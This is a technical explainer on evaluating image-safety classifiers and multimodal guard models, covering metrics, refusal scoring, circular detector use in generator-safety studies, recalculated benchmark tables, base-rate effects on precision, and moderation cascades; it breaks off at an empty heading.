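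A fairer method is to tune each system's threshold on one set of images and test it on another. Choosing the threshold that gives the best result on the test images makes a detector look better than it will be in use.

### Metrics that cover every threshold

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by using average precision to measure how well a detector ranks the images, just as they use it to measure how well an object detector ranks its boxes. In the invented example, Detector A ranks its unsafe images first, second, third and fifth. Precision at those points is 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, so its average precision is 0.95. Detector B ranks its unsafe images first, second, third and seventh, so its average precision is 0.89.

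The other common choice is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It has a simple interpretation:

AUROC = pairs in which the unsafe image scores higher / all pairs of one unsafe and one safe image

A tie counts as half. The ten images make 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A orders 23 of them correctly and B orders 21, so their areas are 0.96 and 0.88. A random ranking would average an area of 0.5 whatever the share of unsafe images. Its average precision would be roughly equal to that share, which is 0.65 in UnsafeBench's sexual category.

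A scores higher on both measures, though B is better at a threshold of 0.6. These scores are useful to someone who can adjust the threshold, but misleading to someone whose product has a fixed one.

These measures also need graded scores. Xu and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, for SafeVision and several other multimodal models. But they describe searching the other models' answers for keywords to get a label, and a label doesn't show how certain the model was. If they had only the labels, each of those models had only one real point on its curve, and the area adds little to its precision and recall.

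### Prompts, votes and refusals

Changing the wording of a prompt can affect a multimodal model's score, much as changing the threshold affects a detector's. Qu and colleagues tested each image with all three of their prompts and took the majority answer. This gave GPT-4V an F1 of 0.709, about the same as with the best prompt alone (0.71) and well above the worst (0.61).

Three answers from one model about the same picture aren't independent, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If they had been independent and each right 70% of the time, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time. The vote protected the team from relying on a bad prompt, but it tripled the number of queries.

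Two of the prompts also helped the models by including the definition of the category that the image came from. For an image from the violence searches, the prompt defined unsafe content as violence. A platform doesn't know in advance which rule an upload might break, so it would have to list every rule in one prompt, which may be harder for the model, or ask about each rule separately, which costs more and gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. The vision-only detectors got similar help, because the team tested them only on categories they cover.

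A smaller language model, RoBERTa, sorted the multimodal model's written answers, so the published F1 measures the two models together, and RoBERTa's mistakes count against the multimodal model. About 0.1% of answers were uncertain, for example when InstructBLIP described a picture without judging it. The team randomly assigned those to "safe" or "unsafe", which can hardly have changed the results.

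Refusals can matter much more. Qu and colleagues counted them as "unsafe", reasoning that the image had triggered the model's safeguards. An invented test of 100 images, 60 of them unsafe, illustrates the possible effect. A model refuses to answer for 8 unsafe images and 2 safe ones. It flags 40 of the remaining 52 unsafe images and 6 of the remaining 38 safe ones.

| How the researchers treat a refusal | F1 |
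|---|---|
| Count it as "flag" | 0.83 |
| Leave the image out | 0.82 |
| Count it as "pass" | 0.75 |
| Count it as an error | 0.74 |

The model's answers are identical in all four rows. Counting refusals as flags inflates the score of a model that refuses often when most of the test images are unsafe. In UnsafeBench's sexual category, 65% of random refusals would count as correct. A vision-only detector always returns a result, so it can't benefit from this rule.

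A system can be credited with a correct flag without recognising what is wrong with the image. When Qu and colleagues tested PerspectiveVision, they counted any flag on an unsafe image as correct, whichever category the model gave. A picture of a stabbing labelled "sexual" would count as correct under that rule but wrong on VisionHarm-T, which scores the category. The looser rule suits a site that blocks everything unsafe, but not one that allows nudity and bans violence.

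### NudeNet as a measuring instrument

Researchers who try to make image generators safer often have thousands of pictures to check, so they use NudeNet to count the nude ones. They give the generator prompts designed to produce nudity and calculate the attack success rate:

attack success rate = pictures that the detector flags / pictures generated

Jain and colleagues used this rate to test TraSCE, a method that steers a generator away from an unwanted subject as it makes a picture. On one set of 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, many of which were strings of seemingly random words, NudeNet flagged 89 pictures when Stable Diffusion 1.4 ran unmodified and 2 when it ran with TraSCE. A drop that large almost certainly means the pictures contained less nudity. Smaller drops are harder to interpret because the rate measures how often NudeNet detects nudity, not how often it is present.

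Suppose a hypothetical generator turns 100 prompts into 50 photographic nudes and 50 harmless pictures. A detector that catches 80% of photographic nudes and raises no false alarms flags 40 pictures. A safety method is then added that only makes every picture look like an oil painting. If the detector catches 40% of painted nudes, it now flags 20 pictures. The measured attack success rate has halved, though the generator produces as much nudity as before. In actual tests on UnsafeBench, NudeNet's classifier missed nudity in an artistic style.

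A generator could also get a perfect score by producing nothing recognisable, so researchers report image quality too. They often use FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from a reference collection, with lower scores being better. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a method called Unlearn-Saliency had an attack success rate of zero on six of seven sets of nudity prompts, but its FID was 44.2, compared with 16.7 for the unmodified generator.

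Measuring violence this way is less reliable. Jain and colleagues used Q16, which flagged 99.6% of the unmodified generator's pictures and 50% of those made with TraSCE. They call violence loosely defined and describe these results as indicative rather than definitive. Q16 also flags plain photographs of revolvers, so a method that removed guns from peaceful scenes could appear to reduce violence.

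The result can also depend on whether researchers count pictures or prompts. Xue and colleagues generated ten pictures for each prompt and reported both the share of pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged and the share of prompts with at least one flagged picture. These are the overall results for FLUX.1 Dev with and without SAeUron, a safety method from earlier work:

| Generator | Pictures flagged | Prompts with at least one flag |
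|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| With SAeUron | 21.0% | 57.3% |

SAeUron reduced the number of flagged pictures, but the flagged pictures came from more prompts. The number of prompts with at least one flagged picture matters more when the concern is a user who keeps trying until a nude picture appears. It is also more sensitive to false alarms. If the detectors wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures at random, about 10% of harmless prompts would have at least one flag.

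### Using one detector to guide and score

At each step of generating an image, some safety methods estimate the finished picture, run a detector on that estimate, and adjust the picture to lower the detector's score. If NudeNet is used both to guide the generator and to score the result, the test is circular. A lower score may mean that the changes removed nudity, or only that they exploited NudeNet's weaknesses, much as calculated noise can fool a classifier without visibly changing the image.

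Jain and colleagues included a circular test of this kind. They compared NudeNet's guidance with TraSCE's steering step on three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, using NudeNet to score both.

| Guidance | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 7.4% | 10.6% | 19.1% | 51.7 |
| TraSCE's steering step | 10.6% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 18.5 |

NudeNet's guidance won on one set, tied on another and lost on the third, and it badly damaged image quality. Using the same detector to guide and score a method therefore doesn't guarantee the best result. The 7.4% is still weak evidence of safety, because it could include nude pictures that the guidance had altered just enough for NudeNet to miss.

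Choi and Yoon avoided direct circularity in their main tests by using LAION's detector to guide the generator and NudeNet to score its output. The two detectors may still share blind spots, such as artistic nudity.

In a side test, Choi and Yoon used NudeNet as the guide and two multimodal models, LLaVA and GPT-4o, as judges. Their method was about equally effective with either guide when judged by these models, so its success probably doesn't depend on fooling one particular detector. A multimodal judge is a useful check, but not every study used one in 2026. Xue and colleagues, for example, relied on Q16 and NudeNet alone.

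A multimodal judge also needs a prompt and a decision rule. Choi and Yoon asked LLaVA for a yes or no, but asked GPT-4o for a probability and counted anything above 0.5 as nudity. GPT-4o gave no score for some of the unsafe pictures, and they treated every refusal as a probability of 1. The definitions in the prompts also differed, since GPT-4o's listed exposed buttocks while LLaVA's mentioned only bare breasts, exposed genitalia and sexual acts. The two judges could therefore disagree about a picture of bare buttocks even if both identified the content correctly and followed their prompts. Labelling a random sample of the pictures by hand, under one written definition, would show how many of the disagreements were mistakes.

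## Comparing scores across papers and recalculating a results table

Researchers who quote an earlier score often keep the model's name but leave out the threshold, prompt and labels behind it. As a result, one name can carry several scores on what looks like the same test. The table shows F1 scores on UnsafeBench's sexual category. (F1 scores in this section are percentages.)

| Model | F1 | Source | Images | What the team ran |
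|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 62.4 | Qu and colleagues | All 1,054 | Whole-image classifier |
| NudeNet | 76.0 | *KidsNanny* | All 1,054 | Apparently the box detector |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 64.2 | *ShieldGemma 2* | About 210, relabelled | Google's own policy in the prompt |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 72.9 | *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* | Not stated | OpenAI's policy in the prompt |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 76.7 | *KidsNanny* | All 1,054 | Default settings |

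Each model's scores differ by more than 12 points. A reader who took one score from each of two papers could easily rank two systems in the wrong order.

### Why the scores differ

NudeNet's two scores most likely differ because the two teams ran different programs. Qu and colleagues used the old whole-image classifier, while the KidsNanny team describe NudeNet as an object detector. UnsafeBench's split into training images (four fifths) and test images (one fifth) can't explain the difference, because both teams used the whole sexual category. The KidsNanny team don't say which classes counted as unsafe or how high a detection box had to score, so nobody could repeat their test exactly.

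Xu and colleagues are a little more specific, saying they flagged an image if NudeNet's "nudity score" was above 0.5. But the detector has 18 labels and no overall nudity score, so a reader still has to guess how they combined the boxes.

*SHIFT* (2026), which introduces a method for steering image generators, is a better model of reporting. It names the NudeNet version (3.4.2), the 320-pixel detector, the threshold (0.6) and the classes. Readers can tell from these details that its NudeNet counts are numbers of boxes, so one nude figure can add several to the total. In another test, the team counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or NudeNet found any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach could count. The NudeNet figure in *SafeRoPE* (2026) is the percentage of images with at least one explicit box scoring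 above 0.65, so readers can't compare it with *SHIFT*'s box counts.

ShieldGemma 2's lowest score comes from its developers at Google, who took test images from UnsafeBench's sexual, violence and self-harm categories and relabelled them under Google's policies. The resulting set had 603 images, almost exactly a fifth of the 3,008 in those categories, so about 210 of them were probably from the sexual category. Google's policy on sexual content bans only explicit or graphic acts, and the relabelling changed many images from unsafe to safe. The KidsNanny team noticed that their score of 76.7 didn't match Google's 64.2. They suggested that the threshold, the prompt or the choice of test images might explain the difference, but didn't mention the new labels.

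Relabelling test images can greatly change a model's score. LlavaGuard scored 84.6 in the KidsNanny team's test, which used the original labels. On Google's relabelled images, it scored 42.1 with Google's policy in the prompt and 37.8 with LlavaGuard's own policy. The two teams may have used different versions of LlavaGuard, but a model that flags nudity in general will raise many false alarms when the labels treat most nudity as safe. ShieldGemma 2's score of 64.2 may therefore reflect better judgement than its score of 76.7.

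The score of 72.9 came from a prompt that included OpenAI's content policy. It is harder to trace because the main text doesn't state whether it covers the whole category or only the fifth set aside for testing. That fifth would contain only about 137 unsafe sexual images, so recall could shift by several points by chance.

The task can also change. Qu and colleagues told each multimodal model which category's definition to apply. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) withheld this information, so the model had to work out which of 11 policies an image might violate. Its main experiment also allowed only 16 training images per policy. Scores from both tests are labelled UnsafeBench, though the newer task is harder.

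### Baselines copied from earlier papers

A results table may include scores taken from earlier papers. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* notes in the caption of its UnsafeBench table that some baselines are "directly cited". The table's sexual-category scores for NudeNet, LAION's detector, MultiHeaded and the Stable Diffusion filter exactly match those of Qu and colleagues.

Copying scores is reasonable if both teams used the same images, labels and rules, but readers can't confirm that here. If the later team ran its own models only on the fifth of UnsafeBench set aside for testing, the table compares scores from different sets of images. The effect on overall scores would probably be small, since Qu and colleagues measured GPT-4V at 70.9 on all of UnsafeBench and 71.7 on the test set. The effect could be larger in a single category.

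The "overall" column has a second problem. The table covers nine categories, but its overall score for InstructBLIP, 55.9, is the same as the one Qu and colleagues reported for all 11. The later team apparently copied that score without adjusting for the two missing categories.

Leaving out a baseline can matter more than copying one. SafeGuard-VL, the team's own guard, scores 72.2 overall, and the best competitor in the table scores 56.5. The table omits GPT-4V, which scored 70.9. Including it would have cut SafeGuard-VL's apparent lead from about 16 points to about 1, though the comparison is rough because GPT-4V's score covers 11 categories instead of nine.

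Four months later, Song and colleagues published scores for four of the same models on UnsafeBench and SafeEditBench. All eight numbers match the earlier paper's to one decimal place. Song and colleagues may have copied them, or rerun the models and got identical results. They list UnsafeBench's test set as 2,037 images. If they tested only PolicyShiftGuard on those images and copied the other models' scores, it is also unclear which images the copied scores in their table cover.

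The choice of images can also change which model looks best. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines MSSBench, a test of whether multimodal models recognise when an image makes a request unsafe. The researchers ranked 14 open models on all 1,200 chat cases. They ranked them again on 176 of those cases, keeping only image pairs of similar size whose metadata gave little clue to the answer. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order.

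### KidsNanny's two stages

A reader can check a results table that gives precision, recall and the number of images in each class. *KidsNanny*, from March 2026, is a useful example because its test set is small and its main table is unusually complete. The figures here come from the paper's first version, so anyone relying on them should check for a later version first.

Vartit Technology built KidsNanny as a cascade, in which a fast model processes every image and passes only some to a slower one. In Stage 1, a vision transformer gives the image a safety probability, and an object detector draws labelled boxes around objects. Stage 2 runs if Stage 1 flags the image, if its result is uncertain, or if the software detects text in the image. A text-recognition program extracts the words, and a language model with 7 billion parameters takes them and the object labels as input and produces a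 verdict and an explanation.

The language model never receives the image. It can read a sexual invitation written across a photograph, but its only information about the people in the photograph comes from Stage 1's labels. If those labels don't record what two people are doing, Stage 2 can't recover it.

The team made two comparisons on the same 1,054 images. They first tested Stage 1 alone against four vision-only systems: NudeNet and three whole-image classifiers (FalconsAI, Adam-ViT and Freepik). They then tested both stages together against two multimodal guards, ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard. The "multimodal" comparison covers only words inside the images, not captions or conversations.

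The company tested its own product and keeps the exact models secret. The team acknowledges the conflict of interest and says it used no UnsafeBench images in training.

### Rebuilding the counts

The sexual category has 683 unsafe images and 371 safe ones. Three steps turn a system's published percentages back into numbers of images:

true flags = recall × 683

all flags = true flags / precision

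false flags = all flags − true flags

NudeNet's recall of 78.18% means it caught 534 unsafe images. Its precision of 73.96% means it flagged 534 / 0.7396, or 722 images in all, so 188 of its flags were false. It correctly passed the other 183 safe images. That makes 717 right answers out of 1,054, or 68.03%, which matches the accuracy in the paper.

| System | Unsafe images flagged (of 683) | Safe images flagged (of 371) | Right answers (of 1,054) | F1 |
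|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalconsAI | 278 | 27 | 622 | 56.3 |
| Adam-ViT | 463 | 107 | 727 | 73.9 |
| NudeNet | 534 | 188 | 717 | 76.0 |
| Freepik | 520 | 79 | 812 | 81.1 |
| KidsNanny, Stage 1 | 608 | 133 | 846 | 85.4 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 639 | About 345 | About 665 | 76.7 |
| LlavaGuard | 567 | 91 | 847 | 84.6 |
| KidsNanny, both stages | 610 | 123 | 858 | 86.2 |
| Flag every image | 683 | 371 | 683 | 78.6 |

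The paper splits its results into two comparisons, which makes it easy to overlook that KidsNanny's vision-only stage did almost as well on these images as LlavaGuard, a multimodal guard with 7 billion parameters that can read text and a written policy. The vision-only stage gave 846 right answers and LlavaGuard gave 847. The complete KidsNanny system beat LlavaGuard by 11 images.

ShieldGemma 2 is the only system whose published figures don't produce whole-number counts, so at least one figure in its row must be wrong. Its recall gives 639 true flags, but its precision of 64.96% then implies 983.7 flags in total. Rounding to 984 gives an accuracy of 63.1%, while the paper reports 64.80%, which is also the accuracy of a program that flags every image.

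### The score for flagging everything

Flagging every image gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Here p is 683 / 1,054, or 0.648, so F1 is 1.296 / 1.648, or 78.6%. No program that ignores the images can be expected to score higher. If a program flagged a random share q of the images, its expected precision would still be about p, but its recall would fall to q. Flagging half the images at random would give an F1 of about 56%.

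NudeNet, ShieldGemma 2, FalconsAI and Adam-ViT all score below 78.6. FalconsAI has the lowest F1 in the table, but it raised only 27 false flags, so it might still suit an operator who wants to remove obvious pornography automatically and leave the rest to people.

A reader can check whether a system distinguishes safe images from unsafe ones by comparing the share of each that it flagged. NudeNet flagged 78% of the unsafe images and 51% of the safe ones. LlavaGuard flagged 83% and 25%. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 94% and about 93%, so on these figures it hardly distinguished between the two.

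That would be very strange for a guard trained to detect sexual content. On Google's internal test, ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 89.7% for its sexual-content policy. Google's test suited its own model, but a complete failure of the guard still seems less likely than a fault in the KidsNanny team's setup, such as a badly chosen threshold or an error in reading the model's answers.

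### More misses in a part than in the whole

The KidsNanny paper also reports results on images with embedded text. From the 1,054 images, annotators who hadn't seen the models' answers picked out 257 that combined text with other visual content. They judged 155 of these unsafe under the benchmark's labels. ShieldGemma 2's reported recall on this subset is 40.00%, so it caught 62 of the unsafe images and missed 93.

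On the full set, its reported recall of 93.56% implies 44 misses. The subset's 257 images all belong to the full set, so a single run can't miss 93 unsafe images in the subset and only 44 overall. If the 93 misses are right, recall on the full set is at most 86.4%, and if the 44 are right, recall on the subset is at least 71.6%.

The safe images show the same contradiction. ShieldGemma 2 apparently passed 79 of the 102 safe images in the subset, but only about 26 of the 371 in the full set. Overall, it flagged about 93% of the full set and 33% of the subset. Two runs with different thresholds or prompts could produce this pattern, though the team say they used a consistent threshold.

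The team concluded from ShieldGemma 2's drop in accuracy, from 64.80% to 54.86%, that embedded text is especially hard for multimodal models. The two results evidently come from different runs, so they can't support that conclusion. It may still be true of ShieldGemma 2, because Google has said that judging text and images together is outside the model's scope.

A smaller discrepancy is that the published accuracies of KidsNanny and LlavaGuard on the 257 images fit a set of 259, with 104 safe images instead of 102. The two extra images barely change the scores, and the simplest explanation is a counting mistake.

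### What the second stage added

Adding Stage 2 raised KidsNanny's accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, or 12 more images classified correctly. The complete system caught two more unsafe images than Stage 1 alone and produced ten fewer false alarms.

The KidsNanny team argues that Stage 2 matters much more when the harm is in the words. On the 44 images where safety depended mainly on embedded text, the complete KidsNanny system caught all 25 unsafe images, while ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 and LlavaGuard caught 14. KidsNanny also wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 safe images.

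However, the team didn't report how Stage 1 did alone on these 44 images. They left vision-only systems out of this test because such systems can't read, but a detector can flag a picture with a threatening or sexual message for some other reason, such as the person in it. Across the full set, the system caught only two more unsafe images with Stage 2 than with Stage 1 alone. Either Stage 1 had already flagged at least 23 of the 25, or Stage 2 caught more than two of the 25 but wrongly cleared some other unsafe images. We can't tell which from the published figures, so they don't show that reading the text produced the perfect recall.

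Twenty-five images are also too few to establish a recall of 100%. If a system's true recall is r, and each image is an independent trial, it catches all 25 with probability r²⁵. A system with a true recall of 90% would do so about 7% of the time. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. When a system catches every one of n images, the usual exact method puts the lower end where the chance of a perfect result is 2.5%:

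lower end = 0.025^(1/n)

KidsNanny caught all 25 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 100%. ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 of 25, for an interval of about 64% to 95%. KidsNanny would have needed to catch 72 out of 72 images for the lower end of its interval to reach 95%.

These intervals describe only the uncertainty from a small sample. They don't account for wrong labels or for a test set that differs from the images an operator receives.

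### Testing two systems on the same images

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether one system is better than another, because both classified the same images. Images that both got right or both got wrong don't help show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the images that exactly one system got right. If the two systems were equally good, each of those images would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

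For the 25 unsafe text images, a reader can run the test from the published counts. KidsNanny caught all of them, so it must have been right on the four that ShieldGemma 2 missed, and there were none the other way. A fair coin lands on the same side four times in a row with probability

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

The difference in recall is not significant at the usual 0.05 level, so it could be luck. LlavaGuard missed 11, and KidsNanny's lead over it in recall is much harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.001).

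KidsNanny's lead over ShieldGemma 2 looks firmer when the safe images are included. KidsNanny classified 36 of the 44 images correctly, and ShieldGemma 2 classified 26. The paper doesn't show which images both models got right, but every possible overlap gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.042. However, a low p-value can't rule out a fault in how the team ran ShieldGemma 2.

Published totals aren't always enough to calculate the test result. KidsNanny's second stage produced a net gain of 12 correct answers, but the result also depends on how many answers that stage changed. The table shows three possibilities.

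| Answers changed from wrong to right | Answers changed from right to wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 21 | 9 | 0.04 |
| 56 | 44 | 0.27 |

The accuracy gain is 12 images in every row. Stage 2 almost certainly helped in the first row, but in the last it may have done little more than replace some errors with others. A team can settle the question by publishing each system's answer for every image. The KidsNanny team ran no significance tests and lists McNemar's test as future work.

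McNemar's test compares right and wrong answers, so it doesn't directly test a difference in F1. Researchers can test that difference with a bootstrap. They draw 1,054 images at random from the original 1,054, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference in F1 between the two systems. They do this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If the range includes zero, the data don't clearly favour either system.

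Related images need to stay together in each draw because, for example, an unsafe photograph and its edited safe version aren't independent evidence. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* gives such intervals for ten differences between pairs of commercial models, using 10,000 draws of whole groups.

### A checklist for reading a results table

- Look for the latest version of the paper, in case the authors have corrected the table.
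- Find out exactly which program the team ran, including its version, threshold, list of classes or prompt.
- Check how many images were safe and unsafe, and whether anyone changed the labels.
- Separate the scores that the team measured from those it copied, and check that the copied ones cover the same images and categories.
- Calculate 2p / (1 + p) and compare every F1 score with it.
- Rebuild the counts. They should be close to whole numbers and agree with the reported accuracy, and no subset should contain more misses than the full set.
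- Turn the winner's lead into a number of images, then look for a confidence interval or a paired test.

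## Using detectors and multimodal models on large volumes of content

In UnsafeBench's sexual category, 65% of the images are unsafe. The share is far lower on most platforms, so a detector that does well on the benchmark can produce many more false flags than true ones. A platform can estimate the ratio from the detector's recall, its false-positive rate and the share of its own images that are unsafe.

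### Precision when unsafe images are rare

Suppose a share p of all images are unsafe, and a detector has recall r and false-positive rate f. True flags then make up r × p of all images, and false flags make up f × (1 − p), which gives:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

In the *KidsNanny* test, NudeNet had a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 51%. LlavaGuard had 83% and 25%.

If a site receives 100,000 images and 1% of them are unsafe, NudeNet would flag 780 of the 1,000 unsafe images and 50,490 of the 99,000 safe ones, assuming its detection and false-positive rates stay the same. Only 1.5% of NudeNet's flags and 3.2% of LlavaGuard's would be correct.

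This projection is too pessimistic for most sites, because many of UnsafeBench's safe images are unusually hard. The KidsNanny paper also tested the models on 11,685 pictures without people, and every model correctly passed about 99% of them. The table repeats the projection with a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
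| NudeNet | 51% | 780 | 50,490 | 1.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 25% | 830 | 24,750 | 3.2% |
| NudeNet | 1% | 780 | 990 | 44% |
| LlavaGuard | 1% | 830 | 990 | 46% |

NudeNet's precision is 29 times as high with the easy safe images as with the hard ones. Replacing NudeNet with LlavaGuard only doubles precision with the hard images and adds two percentage points with the easy ones. If a moderator takes ten seconds to check each flag, checking NudeNet's flags takes 142 hours with the hard images (first row) and 5 hours with the easy ones (third row).

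A real site has a mix of easy and hard images. If 2% of its safe images are as hard as those in UnsafeBench and the rest are as easy as pictures without people, NudeNet's false-positive rate is 0.02 × 51% + 0.98 × 1%, or 2%. Precision is then 28%, and about half of the false flags come from the hard images. If 10% of the safe images are hard, precision falls to 12%. An operator therefore needs to know what share of the site's harmless uploads show swimwear, breastfeeding, sport and similar content, and that share can't be learned from any benchmark.

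Even rounding matters here. "About 99%" could mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, and NudeNet's projected precision would range from 34% to 61%.

Operators that want to remove images without human review might require a precision of 90%. At a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 78%, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.09%, or about one safe image in 1,140. The 371 safe images in UnsafeBench's sexual category are far too few to establish a rate that low. To establish it by the exact method used for KidsNanny's recall, a detector would have to process about 4,200 safe images without any false positives, and those images would have to be a random sample of the site's harmless uploads.

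Multimodal models have the same problem when failures are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes language models that check the text output of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. At first only 0.6% of flags were right, or about 166 false flags for each true one. Precision rose to 49% after the team softened the grading instructions, chose a judge model separately for each of 21 checks, and flagged a case only if repeated runs all failed it. The revised checks still caught every egregious failure in a test set, but the team had made up those failures, so the checks may have missed subtler ones.

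### OpenAI's classifier on live uploads

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material and offered it free to organisations that it vets. Many platforms already use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known material. A classifier estimates whether a new image is abusive, so it can wrongly flag images that hash matching would not.

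The *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an online evaluation separately from an offline one, which used labelled images held out from training. ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety software, built the classifier into its review tool Coop at launch. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision on held-out images can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. Prevalence and the mix of harmless images both change between the two, as in the NudeNet projection.

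Precision is easier to estimate than recall on live traffic, because a team needs labels only for the images the classifier flags. To measure recall, the team would also have to find the abusive images the classifier missed.

The online evaluation compared the new classifier with OpenAI's existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool made N flags and T of them were right, the new one makes 0.52N flags with the same T:

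new precision / old precision = (T / 0.52N) / (T / N) = 1 / 0.52 = 1.92

This agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The ratio doesn't reveal either precision, though, and the same 48% could describe very different tools:

| Old precision | New precision | Fall in false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |

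The old tool's precision can't have been much above 52%, because the new tool's would then exceed 100%. Finding the same number of abusive images isn't evidence of high recall, since both tools may miss the same ones. Reviewers still benefit, because they check about half as many images to confirm the same number of cases.

Early partners reported other figures, which can't be ranked or averaged because they measure different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags. This figure is the classifier's precision above a high threshold on one company's traffic. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate depends on the company's rules as well as on whether the flags were right. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one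 kind of image.

Outside researchers mostly praised OpenAI for publishing the card. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations need such figures to set thresholds and decide when people should review a flag. They also point out a serious disparity, which a single recall figure for all images would have hidden. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore about 38.7%, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

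Rodriguez and colleagues also say that the gap matters in practice only if the test set resembles real cases. They add that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are better, because their developers publish no such card. One of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST, so the assessment isn't fully independent of the launch. ROOST notes that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. It also notes that the card includes a call for shared, independent benchmarks.

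### How a cascade works

Running a large multimodal model on every upload is expensive. Many operators use a cascade instead, which usually works like this:

1. A cheap model gives every image a score.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the image is published and no other model checks it.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the cheap model forwards the image to a slower one, which may also receive the caption and the policy.
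4. The slower model makes the decision, or sends the image to a person.

The average cost per image is

average cost = c₁ + s × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and s is the share of images forwarded. On the KidsNanny team's graphics card, NudeNet took 35 milliseconds per image and LlavaGuard took 4,138. LlavaGuard would need 115 hours to check all 100,000 images. With NudeNet in front and a false-positive rate of 1%, s is 1.77%, the average is 108 milliseconds, and the whole job takes 3 hours. With a false-positive rate of 51%, more than half of the images go to LlavaGuard, and the job takes 60 hours. (The team processed one image at a time. Operators usually process images in batches, which is faster.)

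So false flags at the first stage cost computing time, even when the second stage corrects all of them. Misses are worse, because nothing later in the cascade can correct them. If the first stage forwards a share a of the unsafe images, and the second flags a share b of those, then

overall recall = a × b

Overall recall can't be more than a, because b is at most 1. With NudeNet in front, a is 78%, so even a perfect second model would leave 22% of the unsafe images online. LlavaGuard alone catches 83% of unsafe images, but with NudeNet in front of it, the pair would catch between 61% and 78%, depending on how much their misses overlap.

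### The cases that the second model never receives

The limit on recall is most damaging when the first stage ignores context, because operators often add a multimodal model specifically to catch cases that depend on context. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 unsafe images show nudity or blood, and the other 200 are unsafe only because of words or a caption. The first filter forwards 760 (95%) of the visible cases and 20 (10%) of the context cases. The second model catches 90% of the images it receives from each group.

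The cascade then catches 684 of the visible cases and 18 of the context cases. Its recall on context cases is 9%, although the multimodal model is very good at them. Someone who tested only the second stage, on the images it received, would measure 90% recall on context cases and miss the problem. They would also conclude that context cases are rare, because these make up less than 3% of the unsafe images that reach the second model, compared with 20% of the unsafe uploads.

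*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a large video moderation cascade deployed at TikTok. The first stage, called a router, turns each new video into a vector, compares it with a bank of vectors from known high-risk videos, and forwards only the most similar videos to the second stage. The router needs no labelled training data, and moderators can adapt it quickly by adding examples to the bank. However, it will probably not forward a harmful video unlike any example in the bank.

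The second stage is a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. It receives visual features from the video and a question about one kind of violation, and the team converts its scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability. The paper mentions no title, caption or soundtrack among the model's inputs, so the model's advantage is mainly that it interprets the picture and the rule better.

Wang and colleagues tested the second stage on 50,000 videos. At the best threshold, its F1 was 0.613, compared with 0.368 for an older classifier. They describe this gain of 0.245 as a 66.5% improvement. The older classifier was also multimodal, so the comparison isn't evidence against vision-only detectors. LLaVA scored only 0.313 before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning put it ahead of the older classifier.

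All 50,000 test videos came from the router's output. The team sensibly chose them to match what the second model would receive, but the test excludes videos the router held back, so it can't measure the recall of the whole cascade. The second model's training examples of violations followed the same distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router creates a risk of missed detections.

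The online experiment gives better evidence about the whole system. Across 12 kinds of violation, the new cascade acted on 41% more content on average than the system it replaced, and precision improved by 19%. If both figures are relative changes, the number of correct actions rose by roughly 68%. The cascade evidently caught many violations the previous system missed, though how many it still misses is unknown.

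The reported saving in computation is large, but its exact size is harder to explain. The router removed 97.5% of videos, so the second model still processed 2.5%. By the formula above, the total computation should be at least 2.5% of what running the second model on everything would take, yet Wang and colleagues report 1.5%. The forwarded videos may have needed less computation than average, or the team may have measured the two figures at different times.

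### Recovering the missing cases

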